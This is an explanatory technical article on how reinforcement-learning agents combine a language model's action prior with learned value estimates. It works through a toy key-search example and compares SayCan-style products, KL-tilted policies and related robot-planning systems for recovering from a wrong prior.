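# Combining language-model action priors with learned value estimates, and annealing the prior

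## Action priors, value estimates and what counts as recovering from a wrong prior

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An agent that starts with no knowledge can spend most of its training on actions that any person would immediately rule out. A language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next word, can supply some of the missing common sense. For example, given a description of a house, it will rate a desk as a more likely place for a lost key than an oven. Several lines of research therefore combine an *action prior* from the language model with a *value estimate* learned from experience. The action prior is a probability distribution over the actions available in a situation, which the researcher takes from the model before the agent has learned anything from the task. The value estimate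 is the agent's running estimate of how much reward each action leads to.

*True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows both the benefit and the risk of a language-model prior. In a simulated household, a standard learning algorithm learned nothing until the researchers hid the irrelevant actions from it, while an agent built on a language model with 7 billion parameters learned the best behaviour. But in their simulated kitchen, a language model may keep trying to put tomato and lettuce on the same cutting board. That is sensible in most kitchens, but here a board holds only one item, which the agent can learn only by practice. Any method of combining a prior with experience should be judged by whether the agent comes to choose the best action in cases like this.

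### Reinforcement learning in brief

A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as the text describing its room. An *action* is a move available to the agent in that state. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that scores what just happened. In Tan and colleagues' kitchen task, the agent earns 0.2 for chopping a correct ingredient and 1 for delivering the right dish, and it loses 0.1 for delivering a wrong item and 0.001 for every step. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

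Rewards often come late, so the agent needs a quantity that looks ahead. The value $Q(s,a)$ of action $a$ in state $s$ is the total future reward to expect after taking it, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinking each reward once for every step of delay. Q-learning, a classic method, moves its estimate after each step toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$. In its simplest form this update touches only the action the agent took. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate can therefore miss a better one forever. It needs *exploration*, which means taking actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them. A common recipe is to pick an action at random some small fraction of the time.

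One small example will carry the comparison between methods. An agent in a text game looks for a key, and each round of the game lasts one search. (Researchers call such a one-state problem a *bandit*, and its actions *arms*.)

| Action | Prior | True value |
|---|---|---|
| search desk | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| search drawer | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| search oven | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Someone has hidden the key in the oven, and the desk and drawer hold items of little value. The agent's value estimates start at zero. If it drew its actions from the prior alone, it would earn $0.90 \times 0.2 + 0.09 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 1.0 = 0.199$ per round. Picking among the three at random would earn 0.433, so the language model's prior is worse than a uniform prior in this game.

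### Getting a prior out of a language model

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To score an option, researchers append its text to a description of the state and multiply the probabilities of its tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$:

$$P(a \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(w_i \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}).$$

Dividing each legal action's score by the sum of those scores gives numbers that add up to one. The agent can never choose an illegal action, because the language model only scores the legal actions and doesn't generate any itself.

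Multiplying token probabilities penalises long options, because every factor is below 1. Suppose one option has three tokens with probability 0.2 each and another has five tokens with probability 0.3 each. The products are 0.008 and 0.0024, so the shorter option takes 77% of the prior although each of its tokens is less probable. Tan and colleagues saw the same effect in an example where the right action, "pick up the tomato", has more tokens than "serve the dish". The usual fix is to average the log-probabilities over the tokens, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities and gives 0.2 and 0.3 here. *RELACE* (2026), which describes a method for training language agents, notes that its own scores of this type are not normalised probabilities over actions. To form a prior, the scores must be divided by their sum, which gives 0.4 and 0.6.

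Averaging over tokens can overcorrect for length. The model in the kitchen experiments splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". It gives "ch" a probability of up to 20%, and then "op" a probability of 90 to 99%. If the two probabilities are 0.10 and 0.95, their product is 0.095 but their geometric mean is 0.31, so averaging roughly triples the score because the word is split into two tokens. Tan and colleagues therefore normalized by the number of words instead, and the agent then learned the best policy in all four of their tasks. With no correction for length, the agent learned quickly at first but then collapsed in three of the four. Small differences in wording also affect the scores. Leaving out the article in "pick up the tomato" makes "tomato" extremely improbable, and naming an object several times in the description raises the score of actions that involve it.

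Synonyms also distort the scores. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, observed that a language model spreads its probability over every string that expresses an idea, while the list of options contains only one of them. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 scored "USA" above "Canada", but it scored "Canada" higher when the other option was reworded as "U.S. of A." They correct for rare phrasing by dividing an option's probability after the full question by its probability after a short neutral prompt. Neither this correction nor averaging over tokens is reliable on every task. With the largest GPT-3, the division raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a text continues, it reached 53.5%, compared with 77.2% for averaging over tokens.

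According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), synonyms cannot change the top choice while the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. This condition is less useful for an action prior than for a quiz, because the size of the prior's probabilities matters as well as their order. Suppose the model puts 0.55 on "search desk", 0.10 on "search oven" and 0.35 on "look in the oven", which the game does not accept. The desk leads whether or not the rejected command is counted, but normalizing over the two legal commands gives a prior of 0.85 to 0.15, while the model's probabilities for the two ideas are 0.55 and 0.45.

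Some researchers avoid scoring the option's text. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, Hu and Sadigh (2023) asked the model whether the agent should make each possible move in the card game Hanabi. A move scores 1 if "yes" is more probable than "no", and 0 otherwise, and the prior is proportional to $e^{\beta \cdot \text{score}}$. If one of three moves scores 1 and $\beta = 1$, that move gets a probability of 0.58 and the other two get 0.21 each. Every move keeps a nonzero probability for any finite $\beta$.

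Another way around the length problem is to list the options as A, B and C and read off the probability of each letter. This introduces a bias toward certain letters and positions. *GYROval* (2026) cites work that found a preference for "A" across 43 models, even with the options in random order. The size of the effect in strong models is less clear. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a test of four hosted models in which position bias appeared only where accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95%. An obvious precaution is to average over several orders of the options.

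The main alternative to scoring is to let the model write an answer and map it to a legal action. For many current models this is the only option, because commercial services rarely expose the token probabilities that scoring needs, as *GYROval* notes. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, tried both methods on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. With no learning, an agent that followed the language model's choices won 19% of games when it mapped written answers to actions and 0% when it used scores. The comparison may understate how well scoring can work, because the paper's printed formula exponentiates the probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms. Since $e^p$ is close to 1 for any small $p$, this would produce an almost flat prior. Still, *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites independent evidence that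 the option with the most probable first token often differs from the answer the model goes on to write.

Estimating a prior by counting a handful of the model's written answers gives zero probability to every action that doesn't appear in them. Asking the model to randomise in stated proportions is no use either, because *Failure to Mix* (2025) found that models do this badly and are biased toward particular words and the option listed first.

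### Measuring the distance from a prior

Several methods charge the agent for departing from the prior, and they need a measure of departure. The standard one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of a policy $\pi$ from a prior $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Take an agent that has learned to search the oven 80% of the time and the other two places 10% each. Its divergence from the prior in the key game is

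$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.90} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.09} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.01} = -0.22 + 0.01 + 3.51 = 3.30.$$

Nearly all of it comes from the oven, because the measure heavily penalizes frequent use of an action that has low probability under the prior. If the prior had given the oven zero probability, the last term would be infinite. Swapping the two arguments gives a different value, 1.92.

### Three ways for a prior to be wrong

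A *wrong prior* gives the best action too little probability, or none. The worst case is exclusion, where the best action lies outside the prior's *support*, the set of actions with probability above zero. Any method that multiplies the prior by evidence will keep an excluded action's probability at zero, however strong the evidence. Exclusion often results from how a researcher builds the prior. For example, *Keep CALM and Explore* (2020) used a language model to generate a short list of candidate actions for text games, which excludes every action not on the list.

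Ranking the best action too low is a milder fault, and theory says how much milder. Shufaro, Benor and Mannor (2026), in *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making*, studied a bandit with $K$ arms and a prior that puts probability $1-\epsilon$ on a wrong arm and spreads $\epsilon$ over the rest. They proved that the reward a learner must give up before it can reliably identify the best arm grows with the log-odds

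$$L_0 = \ln \frac{(1-\epsilon)(K-1)}{\epsilon}.$$

In their example, a choice among eight chemotherapy doses with 80% of the prior on the wrong one, $L_0$ is 3.33 and the bound comes to about 30 rounds on a dose one step off the best. These figures do not carry over directly, because their prior is a belief about which arm is best and a language model's action prior may not be. The useful part is the dependence on the logarithm of the prior odds. In the key game, the odds of desk against oven are 90 to 1, with a logarithm of 4.5. Cutting the oven's share a hundredfold, to 0.0001, only about doubles the logarithm, to 9.1, but cutting it to zero makes the logarithm infinite.

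A method can also exclude an action because its estimated value is too low. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) describes a learner that uses older data to put a ceiling on each arm's value. The best arm was worth 0.6 and its rival 0.5. The learner still settled on the best arm when that arm's ceiling was mistakenly set at 0.54, since this is above 0.5. With a ceiling of 0.45 and 500 older samples per arm, it played the rival in almost every round.

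The third fault, a prior that is right in most states but wrong in a decisive one, is the hardest to notice. Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, and the prior gives the correct action a probability of 0.95 in nine states and 0.01 in the tenth. The average is 0.86, but an agent that samples its actions from the prior finishes the task in 0.6% of attempts. Hu and Sadigh found this fault in a small cooperative game in which one player picks up the balls that a partner names and must quit once no good ones remain. A language model of about 6 billion parameters could not determine when to quit. One of Tan and colleagues' household tasks has a similar decisive step, since an agent with milk in one hand and chips in the other must put something down before it can turn on the television. Shufaro and colleagues make the general point that a model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to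 its usefulness, which depends on its error where the decision is made.

### What recovery takes

*Recovery* means learning to choose the best action despite a wrong prior. The agent has to try that action to get data on it, and it needs a rule that lets the data outweigh the prior.

Collecting data can be harder than learning from it, even for methods that would let enough data override the prior. In the key game, an agent that draws its actions from the prior takes 100 rounds on average to first look in the oven, and has a 37% chance of not having looked after 100 rounds. Better exploration methods don't always solve this problem. *Warm-starting Contextual Bandits* (2019) analyses a learner that starts with misleading examples and then favours whichever arm could plausibly be best. The learner can fail to play the best arm for a number of rounds that grows like $e^{1/\Delta}$, where $\Delta$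 is the gap in value between the arms. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) proves a similar result for Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a guess about the world from its current beliefs and acts on that guess. If a good arm is improbable enough under the prior, the agent will almost surely never play it within the allotted rounds, and its loss per round never shrinks.

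Trained language agents get stuck in a similar way. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to turn on a red light bulb. The instructions told it to focus on the bulb first, but there was no bulb in the room, and the agent kept trying to focus on it instead of looking elsewhere. Further training did not help, because the algorithm scored each attempt against the average of a group of attempts, and when all of them fail alike, the scores don't differ and the agent has nothing to learn from. Stronger models can also get stuck. In one run in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), an agent running on Claude Opus 5 saw one combination of gems fail, wrote down a rule never to combine gems of that tier, and kept repeating a plan that scored 426. The benchmark presents this run as an illustration and makes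 no claim about how common the problem is.

The other requirement concerns the rule, and an agent can fail it even after searching everywhere many times and learning all three values exactly. If the agent ranks actions by prior times value, the desk scores 0.18 and the oven 0.01, so the agent will always search the desk. The robot system SayCan also multiplies, but it uses a skill's chance of success instead of its value. A policy proportional to the prior times $e^{Q/\lambda}$ can favour the desk or the oven, depending on $\lambda$.

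Most methods meet one requirement more easily than the other. When a language model shortlists the actions, the agent can choose among them by value alone, but it never gets data on the oven if the oven is not on the list. A fixed penalty for departing from the prior keeps the oven available, but may still prevent its value from determining the choice. Fading out the prior removes that obstacle, but sometimes too late. If the agent has only searched the desk by then, its value estimates will be 0.2 for the desk and 0 for the oven, and without further exploration it will keep searching the desk even after the prior is gone.

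## Multiplying plausibility by the chance that a skill succeeds

The simplest way to combine a language model with experience is to compute two numbers for every option and multiply them. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* with SayCan, a system for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. They built it because a language model can suggest actions that the robot can't carry out. For example, when asked for help with a spilled drink, the model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner when there is none in the room.

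The robot has a library of *skills*, which are short routines such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". Each skill has a text description, a policy that moves the robot, and an *affordance*, the estimated probability that the robot will complete the skill if it starts now. SayCan then works as follows:

1. Write the user's instruction into the prompt (the text that the language model continues), followed by the opening of the robot's reply, "I would: 1."
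2. For each skill, compute the probability that the language model gives to the skill's description as the next step.
3. Multiply this probability by the skill's affordance in the current state.
4. Run the skill with the highest product.
5. Append its description to the prompt and return to step 2. Stop when the winning option is "done".

For the spilled drink, this produces the plan "find a sponge, pick up the sponge, bring it to you, done".

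The affordances for picking things up come from reinforcement learning. The robot gets a reward of 1 if it completes the skill and 0 if it doesn't, so without discounting, the expected total reward is the probability of success. Every "pick up" skill has a low affordance when the robot faces an empty floor, but "pick up the apple" has a high one when an apple is in view.

### What the product assumes

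Let $i$ be the instruction, $s$ the state and $\ell_\pi$ the description of skill $\pi$. SayCan ranks the skills by

$$P(\text{progress} \mid i, s, \pi) \;\propto\; P(\text{success} \mid s, \pi)\; P(\ell_\pi \mid i).$$

Ahn and colleagues derive this from two assumptions. A skill that fails makes no progress on the instruction, and a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability the language model assigns to its description. The ranking also relies on both numbers being calibrated, meaning that events with an estimated probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time.

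The assumption about failure is optimistic. A robot that fails to pick up a full cup may knock it over, leaving the task further from completion, and a product of two probabilities cannot represent that loss. SayCan's loop makes this worse because step 5 appends the skill's description whether or not the skill worked. If the robot drops the sponge, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, and the language model uses that prompt to score the next skill.

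The assumption about success equates the probability of some words with the probability that an action is useful. Ahn and colleagues found that scores are distorted by small differences in wording, as they were in Tan and colleagues' kitchen, and that a prompt full of examples about apples distorts the scores for apples. When they tested plans for 50 instructions in a text-only simulator, 10% of the plans were correct and ended with "done" when the prompt contained no examples, and 88% did when it contained 17, although the skills were equally useful in both cases.

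Another mismatch is that the probabilities of alternative descriptions must sum to one, while the chances of making progress need not. If a user wants three items thrown away in any order, starting with any of them is certain to make progress. But if the language model gives each of those first steps 0.2 and a single bad step 0.4, the bad step gets the highest score when all four are equally likely to succeed.

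The researchers had to calibrate the affordances by hand. They rescaled the learned values for picking so that anything up to 0.2 became 0 and anything from 0.5 upward became 1. These values come from a policy trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, but the arm follows a different policy, which imitates human operators and succeeds more often. Putting an object down has a fixed affordance of 1.0. The affordance for navigation is supposed to depend on distance, but the printed formula leaves distance out and always equals 1. If it was meant to fall linearly from 1 at zero metres to 0 at 100 metres, an object 5 metres away gets 0.95. So within one kitchen, only the affordances for picking vary much.

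These adjustments differ between kinds of skill, so they can change the ranking, whereas an error that scaled every affordance equally would not. "Done", for example, has a fixed affordance of 0.1, so the robot stops only if the language model assigns stopping more than ten times the probability of putting an object down. Even so, most failures on long instructions happened because the plan ended too early.

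### The kitchen experiments

The evaluation used 101 instructions in seven families, ranging from single skills to requests that take more than ten steps. The researchers had defined 551 skills for 17 objects, but for the main tests they used only those that were reliable and useful in longer plans, with 15 objects and five locations. The language model was PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Three human raters judged whether each plan could achieve the instruction, and three judged whether the robot achieved it. A plan or execution counted as a success if two of the three raters judged it successful.

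In a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, 84% of the plans were correct and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The researchers also chose skills by the language model's score alone to measure what the affordances contribute. In a separate test, they kept the affordances but replaced PaLM with FLAN, a weaker model with 137 billion parameters.

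| Instruction family | Number | PaLM with affordances | PaLM alone | FLAN with affordances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 15 | 100% | 73% | 67% |
| Abstract nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% | 60% |
| Abstract verbs ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 100% | 87% | 80% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Embodiment | 11 | 64% | 18% | 64% |
| Crowd-sourced requests | 15 | 87% | 67% | 73% |
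| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% | 47% |
| All: correct plans | 101 | 84% | 67% | 70% |

Affordances helped most with the embodiment instructions, where the right plan depends on where the robot is and what it is holding. "Put the coke on the counter" needs different steps if the can is already in the gripper, and the language model has no information about what the gripper holds. The rise from 18% to 64% is large but amounts to five of 11 instructions. Affordances made no difference when the instruction already listed the steps.

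The overall gap of 17 points somewhat overstates the contribution of affordances. In another test without them, the language model wrote its plan freely and the researchers matched each step to the most similar skill. This version produced correct plans 74% of the time, 10 points below SayCan.

The comparison with FLAN suggests that the two factors fix different errors. Replacing FLAN with PaLM raised the score on long tasks from 47% to 73% but left it at 64% on embodiment tasks, where most failures came from wrong affordances. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of all SayCan's planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordances. The language model's errors included bringing one object when the user asked for two, and misreading requests such as a snack "that isn't an apple". Having the model write a short explanation before scoring the skills helped with negation. Both this and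 the switch to PaLM improved the language model's factor. Today's much stronger models would probably make fewer of these errors, but the affordances still wouldn't correct the ones that remain.

### Feasible is not the same as useful

In the key game, for example, a robot can search a desk, a drawer or an oven about equally well, so suppose that all three affordances are 0.95.

| Action | Prior | Affordance | Product | True value |
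|---|---|---|---|---|
| search desk | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.2 |
| search drawer | 0.09 | 0.95 | 0.0855 | 0.1 |
| search oven | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.0095 | 1.0 |

Multiplying every prior by the same number leaves the wrong ranking unchanged. The oven would rank first only if its affordance were more than 90 times the desk's and more than 9 times the drawer's. If the oven's affordance were 0.95, the desk's would have to be below 0.011, meaning the robot would almost always fail when it tried to search the desk.

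SayCan's affordances predict the reward for completing a skill, but the task rewards finding the key. A thorough search of the desk therefore counts as a success in SayCan, even though it yields only 0.2 in the game. This limitation is easy to miss because the affordances are learned value functions.

A product also has a *veto property*: if one factor is close to zero, the product is close to zero whatever the other factor is. This is what makes SayCan good at ruling out impossible actions. But an affordance is a probability and can't exceed 1, so it can push a skill's score down without limit and can never raise it above the prior. The oven's score can never be higher than 0.01, and the oven can win only if its rivals become infeasible. The veto works in the other direction too, against any skill outside the prior's support. (Mathematically, the product is the policy proportional to the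 prior times $e^{Q/\lambda}$, with the logarithm of the affordance as $Q$ and $\lambda = 1$.)

More rounds of the game don't help, because SayCan learns nothing between attempts. The language model and the affordance functions are fixed and the choice is deterministic, so the robot searches the desk every round. It would do better if a round allowed several searches, because SayCan blocks skills that the robot has already completed. The desk and the drawer would drop out, and the oven would be next. With the affordances above, this works unless the language model assigns "done" at least 9.5 times the probability of the oven. But the robot would start with the desk again in the next round.

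### Later systems that keep the product

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, apply the multiplication to each token instead of each complete skill. While the language model writes a command $w_1, \dots, w_N$, the system weights every candidate token by a *grounding function* $p_G$, which rates how well the partial command fits the physical state:

$$p(w_{1:N} \mid s, i) \;\propto\; \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_{\mathrm{LM}}(w_n \mid w_{1:n-1}, i)\; p_G(w_{1:n} \mid s).$$

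This removes the need for a fixed list of skills. In one comparison, SayCan processed 114 times as many tokens as the fastest version of Grounded Decoding but succeeded more often, at 64% against 50%. A slower version of Grounded Decoding, which tracks several candidate commands at once, succeeded 60% of the time and processed 4.3 times as many tokens as the fastest.

The derivation assumes that the state and the instruction are independent given the command, which is false in the key game. If the command is to search the oven, learning that the key is in there makes it more likely that the instruction was to find the key. The formula leaves out this connection because $p_G$ depends on the state and the command but not on the instruction, so it reflects whether the oven will open but not whether opening it is the right response to the instruction.

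Grounded Decoding can multiply in further factors, such as safety and user preferences. In a box-packing task, Huang and colleagues gave commands that mention a knife or a red box a factor close to zero, effectively vetoing them for safety. Commands that mention one of the user's preferred objects got a factor of 0.5, and all others got 0.1. Success rose from 11% with the language model alone to 79%. In the key game, the same preference would favor the oven by a factor of 5, which would still leave the desk ahead by 18 to 1. A designer could choose a stronger factor, but would need to know already where the key is.

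In the real kitchen, the system planned 58% of ambiguous requests correctly, compared with 33% for SayCan. That gain came from a different change, which added information to the language model's judgement of the task. For "bring me the fruit", an object detector helped the language model list the fruits present, and the system then used SayCan's usual scoring.

*ConceptBot* (Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025) also improves the language model's score. The system looks up each object in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, and adds relevant facts to the prompt, such as that a ceramic bowl is fragile or that a certain mushroom is poisonous. It still selects skills by combining a language-model score with an affordance. ConceptBot reached 87% against SayCan's 31% on requests that leave part of the goal unstated, and 76% against 15% on tasks involving a hazard. So a system that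 multiplies the two scores can recover from a wrong task judgement if the missing fact is general knowledge that someone has written down, but ConceptNet doesn't contain facts about a particular house, such as where the key is.

Other recent work puts more effort into estimating feasibility. *SAVOR* (2025), a study of robots that help people eat, uses SayCan as a baseline. The study uses a newly trained affordance model because the original was never released, and this model also predicts only whether each skill will succeed. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Text2Motion, a planner that multiplies the language model's estimate of a skill's usefulness by the skill's chance of success after the earlier steps of the plan. In one sample plan, the robot picks up a hook, pulls a box with it, and then picks up the box. This kind of planning catches steps that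 will be impossible later, but it would not rule out searching the desk, which is possible at every stage.

*EmbodiedSkills* (2026) also uses a world model's forecasts of what actions will do to select among them. A forecast that the desk will be empty would be relevant to the task in a way that an affordance is not, but the world model could make that forecast only with some evidence about where the key was.

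### Adding a payoff

*SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) adds a third factor that concerns the task. The language model proposes a handful of actions with their probabilities (Say), a second model rates whether each is feasible (Can), and a third estimates how much each contributes to reaching the goal (Pay). An action's score is the product of all three. Pay is trained on 400 to 800 demonstrations by an expert planner for each task. The last action of a demonstration has a target value of 1, and the target is multiplied by a constant, such as 0.6, for each step back toward the start. Actions taken from other demonstrations have a target of 0.

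Even a correct payoff may be too weak to overcome a wrong prior. If Pay equalled the true values in the key game, the equal affordances would cancel out and the ranking would again be by prior times value, which leaves the desk ahead by 18 to 1. Training on demonstrations could give a sharper contrast, since the target for searching the desk would be 0. The oven would rank first if Pay were 1 for the oven and below 1/90, or about 0.011, for the desk. But an expert would first have to demonstrate that the key is in the oven, because the robot's own searches play no part in the training.

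Pay added less than Can. With Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter language model, and one action chosen at a time, adding Can raised the number of successful plans in a grid-world task from 62 to 81 out of 100, and adding Pay raised it to 88. In a simulated household, the number rose from 32 to 49 and then to 52. On two tasks with disks and blocks, Can and Pay together added 2 or 3 successful plans. Hazra and colleagues then replaced the language model's proposals with a list that always contained the correct action and two others. This raised the full system's successes on the disk puzzle from 50 to 92. Much of the earlier failure was therefore due to the list of proposals, which Can and Pay cannot extend.

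The learned factors can also override a language model that is right. Hazra and colleagues tested the system on unfamiliar versions of its tasks, with new colours or more objects. On a task of placing blocks in bowls, the language model Flan-T5 succeeded 94 times out of 100 by itself, 26 times with Can, and 18 times with Can and Pay. Can and Pay had learned from the familiar versions and gave low scores to good actions in the new ones. In the grid world, however, adding Can raised the same language model's successes from 1 to 28. The product gives all its factors equal weight, so whether it helps or hurts depends on which factor is wrong.

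### Adding feedback

These systems respond to the outcome of the robot's own actions only when it changes what is feasible. After each skill, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) writes into the prompt whether the skill succeeded and, in some versions, which objects are visible or what a person has said. The language model itself stays unchanged. The kitchen version keeps SayCan's affordances, so the feedback changes only the language model's factor.

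The researchers ran 120 trials in the kitchen, and in some of them people deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks, compared with 48.7% when the prompt included success or failure and 60.4% when it also included a list of objects supplied by a person. The difference was largest under interference. On tasks that combined moving around with handling objects, SayCan never succeeded, while the version with both kinds of feedback succeeded 75% of the time. Most of this improvement came from recovering from failed skills, which differs from recovering from a wrong prior because the robot can try again to grasp a can without reassessing whether the can was the right object.

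But feedback can also change which object the robot chooses. In one simulated task, the robot had to put any two blocks in a bowl and tried a purple block that it couldn't lift. After a person hinted that the block was too heavy, the language model proposed finding a lighter one, and the robot completed the task. In the key game, a line reporting that the desk held no key could similarly send the robot to the drawer or the oven.

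Relying on this feedback has two problems. Each round of the key game ends after one search, so the report is useful only if the next prompt includes it, and the system as described keeps no such record between tasks. Even when the prompt includes the report, it may not change the language model's output. Huang and colleagues saw planners propose skills for objects that were not in the scene, despite the feedback. The method doesn't specify how many reports of an empty desk should overturn odds of 90 to 1.

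## The language model as a Bayesian prior over actions

Bayes' rule updates a belief by multiplying the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the evidence's probabilities under those hypotheses. A language model's action prior can serve as the initial belief, but a value estimate is a number rather than an observation, so the rule still lacks evidence. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews *control as inference*, a framework that supplies the missing evidence by conditioning on an imaginary observation.

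### Deriving the tilted policy

The framework attaches to each action a variable $O$, which equals 1 if the action is "optimal" and 0 otherwise. The probability that $O=1$ grows exponentially with reward. For the total future reward $Q$, with the *prior strength* $\lambda$ setting the scale, it is

$$P(O=1 \mid s,a) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

Given $O=1$, Bayes' rule assigns each action the probability

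$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_b p(b \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,b)/\lambda}.$$

This *tilted policy* is the prior $p$ reweighted toward high-value actions. Levine assumes a uniform prior, since adding $\lambda \ln p(a \mid s)$ to the reward has the same effect as using any other prior $p$. Yan and colleagues explicitly use the language model's distribution as $p$.

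A probability can't exceed 1, so $e^{Q/\lambda}$ can be read as a probability only if every $Q$ value is zero or less. Subtracting the largest value from all of them ensures this, and the subtraction cancels when the formula divides by $Z$. The calculation for the key game, with $\lambda = 0.1$, is as follows.

| Action | Prior | Value minus 1 | Probability of $O=1$ | Prior × probability | Tilted policy |
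|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| search desk | 0.90 | −0.8 | 0.00034 | 0.00030 | 2.9% |
| search drawer | 0.09 | −0.9 | 0.00012 | 0.00001 | 0.1% |
| search oven | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 97.0% |

The same policy also comes out of an optimisation problem that makes no mention of inference. Suppose an agent wants a high expected value but pays a KL penalty for departing from the prior. For a single state, its objective is

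$$J(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p).$$

Rearranging the definition of the tilted policy gives $Q(a) = \lambda \ln \frac{\pi^*(a)}{p(a)} + \lambda \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \lambda \ln Z - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the tilted policy is the unique optimum, with a score of $\lambda \ln Z$.

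In the key game with $\lambda = 0.1$, the tilted policy scores 0.543. An agent that always searches the oven scores 0.539, and one that always searches the desk scores 0.189. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty for always searching the oven is $0.5 \ln 100 = 2.30$, which lowers that agent's score to −1.30, while always searching the desk scores 0.147. An agent that knows exactly where the key is will then mostly search the desk, because doing so maximizes its objective.

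### Product against tilt

Ranking the actions by prior times value keeps the desk ahead of the oven by 18 to 1. The tilt has a parameter that can change this ratio, while ranking by the product has none.

| Prior strength $\lambda$ | Desk | Drawer | Oven | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 97.0% | 0.98 |
| 0.178 | 48.6% | 2.8% | 48.6% | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 88.0% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 0.23 |
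| 1 | 89.7% | 8.1% | 2.2% | 0.21 |

The best action $a^*$ overtakes a rival $b$ that the prior prefers when

$$\lambda < \frac{Q(a^*) - Q(b)}{\ln\big(p(b)/p(a^*)\big)}.$$

The threshold for the oven against the desk is $0.8/\ln 90$, or about 0.18. It depends on the prior odds only through their logarithm, so cutting the oven's prior probability a hundredfold would roughly halve the threshold. If that probability were zero, no positive $\lambda$ would be low enough to favor the oven.

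The threshold is in units of reward. If the game gave 100 points for the key and scaled the other rewards to match, the threshold would be 18, so a paper's choice of $\lambda$ is hard to interpret without its reward scale. The product doesn't have this problem, since multiplying every value by 100 doesn't change how it ranks the actions.

However, adding the same constant to every value can change the product's ranking, though it should make no difference. Suppose each search carries a penalty of 0.2. The values become 0, −0.1 and 0.8, and the products become 0, −0.009 and 0.008, so the oven now ranks first. With a bonus of 1 per search instead of the penalty, the desk would lead again, at 1.08 to the oven's 0.02. If all three values were −1, the product would rank the oven first because it is the least plausible place. Adding a constant to every $Q$ does not change the tilted policy, because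 it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor.

SayCan avoids negative numbers by multiplying two probabilities, the language model's probability for an action and the action's affordance. This is equivalent to tilting the language model's prior by the logarithm of the affordance. Replacing that logarithm with a task value removes the limit on how much good results can raise the probability of an implausible action. However, an impossible action with a value of 0 then keeps some probability, whereas an affordance of 0 would rule it out.

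These comparisons assume that the agent already knows the values. Suppose instead that it has learned the values of the desk and the drawer, but its estimate for the oven is still zero, its initial value. Sampling from the prior alone would search the oven once in 100 rounds on average. The tilted policy searches it once in about 146 rounds at $\lambda = 0.5$, and once in about 690 at $\lambda = 0.1$, the setting that would make the agent choose correctly once it knew the values. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the agent search the oven less often because it gives more weight to the data, which so far favour the desk.

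### Where the Bayesian reading holds

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes the strongest case for calling the tilted policy Bayesian. Korbak and colleagues consider fine-tuning a language model to produce text that earns a higher reward, for example for being inoffensive. Maximising the reward alone would give a model that produces only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward is perfect and the exploration is thorough. A KL penalty prevents this because the optimum is then the original model tilted by the reward. They interpret this optimum as a posterior, with the original model as the prior and $e^{r/\lambda}$ as the evidence.

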